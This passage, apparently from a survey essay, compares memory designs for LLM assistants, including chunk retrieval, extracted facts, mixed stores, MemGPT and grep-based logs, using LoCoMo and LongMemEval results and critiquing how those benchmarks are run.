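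Zhou, Zhou and colleagues also found almost no difference between the two versions of Mem0, which scored 6.2 and 6.5 on LoCoMo. Both scores are so far below those in other studies that the comparison is uninformative. Adding links between similar chunks did not improve An's pipeline either. It scored 43.1% with the links and 43.9% without them.

MemOS offers fast extraction, which changes the text less, and fine extraction, in which a language model selects and rewrites more. On LoCoMo, fast extraction scored 40.8 and fine extraction scored 5.0, but on LongMemEval fine extraction did slightly better. Because fine extraction's score collapsed on only one benchmark, the cause may be a technical fault rather than lost detail. Two of the study's authors also helped develop MemOS, but the result doesn't favour the more elaborate setting.

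### Why chunk retrieval can score 44% or 89% on LoCoMo

The chunks in *Fidelity Before Structure* scored 43.9% on LoCoMo, and those in RAW-RAG scored 89.07%. The weaker reader produced the higher score, since RAW-RAG used GPT-4o mini and the other pipeline used GPT-4o. Placing the known results in order explains part of the difference:

| Pipeline | Questions | Reader's instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
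| An's chunks | 699, without single-hop | Concise answer | 43.9% |
| An's chunks | All 1,540 | Concise answer | 65.1% |
| RAW-RAG | All 1,540 | Shortest possible answer | 85.78% |
| RAW-RAG | All 1,540 | Seven steps | 89.07% |

The choice of questions accounts for 21 of the 45 points, because single-hop questions are the easiest and make up more than half of the usual set. RAW-RAG's longer instructions account for another three. The remaining gap, between the second and third rows, is about 21 points and has several causes, but no experiment has measured how much each one contributes.

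Retrieval depth is probably one of them. RAW-RAG chooses from 128 candidates instead of 30, uses windows about twice as long, and adds the complete turns around them. In An's pipeline, with GPT-4o mini as the reader, lengthening the chunks from 512 to 768 characters raised the score on the 699 questions from 43.1% to 47.2%.

The judge's instructions may be another cause. An told the judge to be strict and reject partial answers, while some teams tell theirs to be generous. Several studies have swapped one judge model for another under the same instructions, but this doesn't measure the effect of the instructions.

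The same pipeline can score differently from one month to the next. An's chunks scored 43.9% in June 2026 and 47.4% in July, and items rose from 28.0% to about 30%. Rejudging the June answers gave nearly the original scores, so the change came from the GPT-4o service that wrote the answers. A three-point lead over an earlier month's score could therefore come entirely from a change in the provider's service.

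RAW-RAG's 89.07% is far above the 72.30% listed for full context with the same reader, but the two scores probably come from different prompts, since the 72.30% matches the figure in Zhou and Han's earlier paper. When An used one reader and one judge for both methods, full context scored 74.4% and chunks 65.1% on the 1,540 questions.

### The evidence by type of question

The next table includes only experiments that kept the reader and judge the same and gave the stored form to the reader as evidence. It leaves out results for forms used only as an index, such as Hu and colleagues' graph. A dash means these studies provide no controlled result. The row for short documents averages Zeng and colleagues' F1 scores on the three multi-hop benchmarks, with repeated search. All other figures come from An, where the summaries are rolling.

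| Question type | Chunks | Summaries | Extracted facts or items | Triples | SQL database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, LoCoMo | 82.6% | – | 49.3% | – | – |
| Several facts, LoCoMo | 35.5% | 5.3% | 22.3% | – | – |
| Several facts, LongMemEval | 62.8% | – | 34.7% | – | – |
| Several facts, short documents | 66.0 | 64.5 | 67.6 | 65.6 | – |
| Time, LoCoMo | 50.2% | 0.9% | 31.2% | – | – |
| Updated facts, LongMemEval | 77.8% | – | 69.4% | – | – |
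| Exact wording, planted facts | 90.5% | 14.0% | 93.0%, with quotations | – | – |
| No answer available, LoCoMo | 6.5% | – | 15.0% | – | – |
| Totals and counts | – | – | – | – | – |
| The user's tastes | – | – | – | – | – |

Triples have only one result because Zeng and colleagues did not divide their LoCoMo scores by question type. The SQL column is empty, although databases have the clearest theoretical advantage on totals. ChatDB's fruit-shop test doesn't belong in that column because it changed both how the model stored the records and how it did its arithmetic.

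A fair test would have one model extract the payments from a conversation and save them as sentences in one store and as rows in another. Three readers would then answer questions like Mara's total, one from each store and one from the original messages, and all three would be able to run code. Comparing their answers would show whether the rows themselves improve accuracy or only the ability to calculate does.

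## Stores that combine forms, and models that search their own memory

A memory system can combine several forms. It can search several kinds of item together and give the reader the best of each, as Zeng and colleagues did with their mixed store. It can also search short items derived from the conversation and give the reader the original text they point to, as Hu and colleagues did when they used entity descriptions to find whole sessions. In both cases, a program fixes the steps in advance. In some newer systems, the model chooses what to save, what to search for and when to stop.

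### Searching several forms together

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mandol*, describe a store with four kinds of memory: the original messages, chains of events, a graph of entities, and the user's preferences. A language model writes the last three and links each item to the messages it came from. The search itself doesn't use a language model:

1. A small classifier chooses which kinds of memory to search. A question about time, for example, needs the events and the original messages.
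2. The system searches each kind by matching words and by comparing embeddings, then merges the results.
3. It follows links from the best items to their neighbours, and a reranker scores them all.
4. It discards items that score far below the median.
5. If two items conflict or come from the same message, it keeps the one with the better combination of relevance, recency and source. Original messages have a source weight of 1.0, events 0.8 and entities 0.6.
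6. It fills a fixed number of tokens with items that are relevant and don't repeat one another.

The fifth step could protect Mara's cashew instruction. If the store holds both her message and a preference derived from it, the source weight favours her own words, which include the exception. But favouring recent items can mislead. In the paper's example, a user who likes coffee later enjoys a Chinese tea and wants to try more. Mandol drops the coffee preference when recommending a drink, although someone can like both.

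With GPT-4.1 mini as the reader, Mandol scored 92.21% on LoCoMo and 88.40% on LongMemEval. EverMemOS, the closest rival, scored 91.97% and 83.00%. The LoCoMo lead is about four questions. Zhang and Guo's team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Microsoft Research, didn't compare Mandol with a plain chunk store and a reranker. In tests by Bao and colleagues with the same reader, RAW-RAG scored 1.5 points higher than Mandol on LoCoMo and 0.9 points lower on LongMemEval, so mixing forms may add little accuracy, though it does save text. Mandol gave the reader about 2,300 tokens per LongMemEval question, a little over half of what RAW-RAG used in its leanest setting.

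### Derived keys that point to raw text

TriMem, the system by Sun and colleagues, records a source identifier with every extracted fact. After Mara's session on 9 May, one entry might look like this:

```
key:    Mara doesn't want cashew suggestions
source: 9 May, message 4
```

When someone asks exactly what Mara said about suggesting cashews, the search finds this key. The program then follows the identifier and gives the reader message 4, which contains "never suggest cashews unless I'm cooking for others". The key leaves out the exception, but this does no harm because the answer comes from the message.

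| What the model extracted | Result |
|---|---|
| The instruction with its exception | The reader gets her exact words |
| The instruction without its exception | The reader still gets her exact words |
| "Mara is careful about food" | The search may rank the key too low to find the message |
| Nothing | No key leads to the message |

A store that also searches the raw text can recover from the last two failures. *Memory-R2* labels each fact with the turn it came from. Microsoft describes a similar design for its Memora system, with short labels for searching and fuller content for the reader.

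*MGMem* (Huang, Tong and Xia, 2026) produces its keys with a conventional language parser instead of a language model. The parser lists the people, things, activities and dates mentioned in each part of a conversation, called an episode, and also finds the mentions in a question. For each mention in the question, the system looks for an exact match, then for similar mentions that occur alongside the question's subject, and finally for similar mentions anywhere. The model answering the question receives the five best episodes as raw dialogue.

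An episode's score is mainly a sum over its matching mentions:

score = Σ √(log(N / n)) × w²

N is the number of episodes and n is the number that contain the mention. The weight w is 1 for an exact match and the cosine similarity otherwise. Suppose Mara's history has 100 episodes and two mention cashews. With natural logarithms, an exact match on "cashews" adds √(log 50), or 1.98. If the question contains "nuts" instead, and its similarity to "cashews" is 0.6, the match adds 0.71. "Mara" adds nothing because she appears in every episode.

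On LoCoMo, with GPT-4o mini as the reader, MGMem scored 75.89%, EMem scored 73.29%, and a search of the raw dialogue that combined embeddings with BM25 scored 66.62%. MGMem and the raw-dialogue search both gave the reader raw dialogue, so the 9.27-point gap between them is good evidence that MGMem's keys themselves help. Adding a reranker to the raw-dialogue search might have closed much of that gap. RAW-RAG, which has one, scored 13 points higher than MGMem with the same reader, though under a different prompt and judge. The researchers chose MGMem's settings on one of the ten conversations, but leaving that conversation out didn't change the ranking. On LongMemEval, they describe MGMem only as competitive overall.

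Some keys lead to another derived text instead of the original. Borro, Macarini and colleagues (2026), in *Memori*, describe a commercial system that works in three steps:

1. A model turns each conversation into triples and a short summary, and links every triple to the summary.
2. The system searches the triples with embeddings and BM25.
3. The reader receives the best triples and the summaries linked to them.

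The summaries can supply some of the background that a triple lacks, such as why someone made a decision. But if both the triple and the summary omit Mara's exception, the reader can't recover it.

Memori scored 81.95% on LoCoMo with 1,294 tokens per question, while full context scored 87.52%. On questions about time, Memori scored 80.37% and full context scored 92.70%. All five authors work for Memori Labs, the product's maker, and they took the scores for full context and rival products from an earlier paper. GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions and also judged the answers, and it was told to grade generously. Memori's low token count is therefore better established than its higher score than rival products.

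### MemGPT and memory inside the prompt

MemGPT, introduced in 2023, lets the model manage its own memory. The design imitates an operating system, which moves data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. According to Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), from the company formed by MemGPT's developers, core memory stays in the prompt, while the conversation history, an archive and any files stay outside it. The model moves text between them with function calls, which are structured requests that a program carries out. In simplified form, Mara's assistant might make these calls:

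```
edit_core("lives in Leeds", "lives in Porto, keeps Leeds flat until June")
add_to_core("never suggest cashews unless I'm cooking for others")
save_to_archive("10 March: paid €40 for an allergy test")
search_archive("allergy test")
```

Core memory suits standing instructions because it is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for them. If Mara asks for a dinner menu without mentioning nuts, a search based on her request could easily miss the message of 9 May. Space in core memory is limited, so the model has to select which instructions are important enough to keep there.

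### Notes and logs in files

Many current agents, particularly coding agents, use ordinary files as memory. *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) describes how coding agents save their history to files when the prompt fills up, then alternate between searching the files and reading parts of them. It adds that the agents in Anthropic's research system save plans and pass findings to one another in a similar way. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of three leading laboratories, also let the model run command-line tools such as grep, which returns every line matching a given pattern.

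*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) presents GrepMem, a system that uses grep to recover what compaction loses. GrepMem keeps a summary in the prompt and adds every message, tool call and result to a plain-text log. After the first compaction, the model can search the log without embeddings or an index. Searching helps only if the model detects that something is missing from the summary.

For Mara's total, grep has an advantage over a search that returns the best 15 chunks, because using grep to search for "€" returns every line with that sign, however many payments she has made. But it would miss a payment written as "25 euros" and would also return prices the assistant had quoted to her.

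Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, have the model write organised notes as well. Their system, SoMem, works as follows:

1. It saves the original messages and never changes them.
2. The model writes notes in files arranged by topic. Each statement has a date and a reference to its source messages.
3. The model copies lasting preferences and instructions into a small core file, which goes into every prompt.
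4. A program rejects any edit with a broken reference. From the accepted notes, it builds a timeline, an index of links and a list of recent entries.
5. To answer a question, the model searches and reads these files for up to 20 turns.

The team also tested what each part of the memory contributed by having GPT-6 Luna answer the LoCoMo questions with access to different parts of the same stored memory.

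| What the model could use | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Time | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and original messages | 94.53% | 83.33% | 88.16% | 88.96% |
| Original messages only | 92.51% | 76.95% | 85.67% | 86.04% |
| Notes only | 83.35% | 82.98% | 78.50% | 80.32% |
| Full history in the prompt, no search | 94.17% | 80.85% | 72.59% | 84.22% |

The notes helped most with questions that combine several facts, while the original messages supplied details and dates. Removing the messages hurt performance three times as much as removing the notes. Each condition had only one run, but the experiment tests combining forms more directly than a comparison between products does.

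On LongMemEval, SoMem scored 76.50% overall and full context scored 65.80%. On updated facts, however, full context scored 92.31% and SoMem 77.56%. SoMem checks that a reference leads to a real message, but not that the note is accurate or complete. The notes work with other models. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote them, four different reader models scored between 92.34% and 93.25% on LoCoMo.

### Keyword search or embeddings

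In 2025, Letta, which sells a platform for building agents, put each LoCoMo history in a file and let GPT-4o mini search it. This simple agent scored 74.0%, compared with 68.5% for Mem0's graph version. The result isn't evidence for keyword search alone, because the system also computed embeddings of the files and its rules required the agent to start with an embedding search. RAW-RAG, also using GPT-4o mini, later scored 15 points higher than Letta's agent with a single search.

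*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison by a team at the consultancy PwC, tested grep and embedding search on 116 LongMemEval questions. The tests ran in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and the team's own agent program, Chronos. When search results went straight into the prompt, grep scored higher with all ten combinations of model and program. When the program saved the results to a file that the model had to open, each method did better in five. That change lowered GPT-5.4's score with grep in Codex from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the search was the same.

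A second experiment varied the number of irrelevant sessions in the history. Its largest setting used the full history, like the first experiment, but the scores were quite different.

| Model and program | Grep, first experiment | Embeddings, first experiment | Grep, second experiment | Embeddings, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1% | 83.6% | 89.7% | 92.2% |
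| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7% | 75.0% | 94.0% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 91.4% | 82.8% | 86.6% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 89.7% |

In the second experiment, embeddings scored higher in five of the nine combinations that had both scores at full length. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its evidence that grep is better is weak. Chronos also began every question by giving the model 15 results from an embedding search, even in the grep condition. Both methods searched the original turns and a list of dated events that a model had extracted.

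The study's explanation of the trade-off is still plausible. Grep is precise when the model guesses the right word, but finds nothing if the model searches for "allergy" and Mara wrote "reaction". Embeddings can connect the two words, but also return passages that are only on a similar subject. An agent with both tools can try the other when one fails.

### What repeated search gains and costs

A single search has to find everything from the wording of the question. If someone asks why Mara was tested, a model that can search again might first find the test of 10 March, then look for earlier messages about peanuts and find her suspicion. The model can also improve the query, as in Letta's example of turning "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" into "Calvin motivation setbacks".

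TA-Mem, the system by Yuan and colleagues, gives the model tools to look up a person, keyword or tag, search events or facts by similarity, and list everything recorded about someone. If a lookup finds nothing, the model can retrieve the list of available keywords and try again. A cache removes passages that the model has already received.

TA-Mem took an average of 2.71 rounds and 3,755 tokens per LoCoMo question. The model finished nearly 98% of questions within four rounds, and allowing more rounds brought little improvement. TA-Mem's F1 on questions about time was 55.95, compared with 48.93 for Mem0, but Mem0 scored higher on the other three question types. The average F1, weighted by the number of questions of each type, was 44.3 for TA-Mem and 45.1 for Mem0, which used less than half as many tokens.

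Repeated search costs more than the length of the retrieved text suggests. Each time the model decides what to do next, it reads everything in the prompt again, a build-up that *Toward Efficient Agents* identifies as a main source of cost. Suppose that the instructions and question take p tokens and each search adds s tokens. With n searches and a final answer, the model reads

(n + 1) × p + s × n(n + 1) / 2

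tokens, not counting its own requests. With p = 500, s = 1,000 and three searches, this comes to 8,000 tokens. Fetching the same 3,000 tokens in one search would take only 3,500. Caching makes the repeated part cheaper, but the user still has to wait for one model call after another.

Cai and colleagues measured these costs on LongMemEval and did not count the final answer as a call. The accuracies are with GPT-5 mini as the reader.

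| System | Model calls while searching | Seconds per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0 | 8.4 | 57.20% |
| Threader | 0 | 8.7 | 90.60% |
| A-Mem | 1.00 | 12.4 | 67.20% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 3.03 | 51.0 | 75.00% |
| EverMemOS | 1.75 | 53.7 | 84.80% |
| Self-RAG | 6.55 | 93.5 | 76.60% |
| MemU | 19.09 | 199.5 | 71.60% |

Self-RAG, which searches repeatedly and evaluates what it finds, took over ten times as long as Threader and was 14 points less accurate. The team built Threader, and the other systems differ from it in much more than the number of calls. Still, the table provides no evidence that extra searches can make up for a poor first one.

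A model that searches better may need fewer searches. When Fu and colleagues raised GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from high to the next level on 200 BEAM questions, its answers improved, and it made fewer searches and used fewer tokens in total.

### Choosing a form for each case

FluxMem, introduced in *Choosing How to Remember* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), chooses one of three forms for each episode of a conversation: a chronological list, a graph of entities, or a hierarchy of topics. A very small neural network chooses the form based on 12 features of the conversation, such as its length and its references to time. To create the training data, the team ran each example with all three forms and labelled it with the one that gave the best combination of answer quality and use of memory.

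With GPT-4.1, FluxMem scored 72.43% on PersonaMem, ahead of the next-best system at 63.25%. Removing any one form lowered the average across question types by 2.2 to 4.5 points, so all three seem useful. But the published tests don't include a version that chooses a form at random or always uses the same one, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from choosing well.

*LeanMem* (2026) also stores several forms, but chooses the evidence when a question arrives. With GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 91.80% on LongMemEval, about four points above RAW-RAG's main result with the same reader. It used 3,620 tokens and 2.16 seconds per question. Building the store took 117,610 tokens, little more than the length of the history, so its accuracy didn't depend on rereading the conversation many times.

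### Learning what to write

A model can be trained to manage memory instead of following a fixed prompt. *MemReader*'s larger model (4 billion parameters) evaluates each turn, then saves it, ignores it, holds it until more is known or searches earlier memories. It might hold Mara's suspicion about peanuts until the test result arrived, but it would then need to save both to keep the reason for the test.

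Other systems use reinforcement learning. The model tries different ways of writing to memory, and training makes the choices that led to better answers more likely. Memory-R1, an early example, trained one agent to add, change and delete memories and another to select from them. But a reward for the final answer doesn't show which of many earlier decisions were responsible for it. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) addresses this by training a second model to score individual steps.

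*Uni-Mem* (2026) lists LoCoMo scores of 61.51% for Memory-R1 and 71.26% for Memory-R2. Memory-R2 reached 77.87% with GPT-OSS-120B as the reader, so the choice of reader can matter almost as much as better training. Training and testing used separate parts of LoCoMo, so a model may learn what LoCoMo's questions tend to cover instead of what is generally worth saving.

*CMI-Mem* (2026) uses a harder test, training on LongMemEval and testing on LoCoMo. It also reports a score of 42.3% for Memory-R1 on MemoryAgentBench, with the recent Qwen3.7-Max as the reader. RAW-RAG, which isn't trained to choose what to save, scored six points higher with the much older GPT-4o mini, though the two studies may have averaged the benchmark's parts differently.

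Training can also teach a model to discard information it should keep. If no training question is about prices, the model gets no reward for recording Mara's €40 and may learn to leave prices out.
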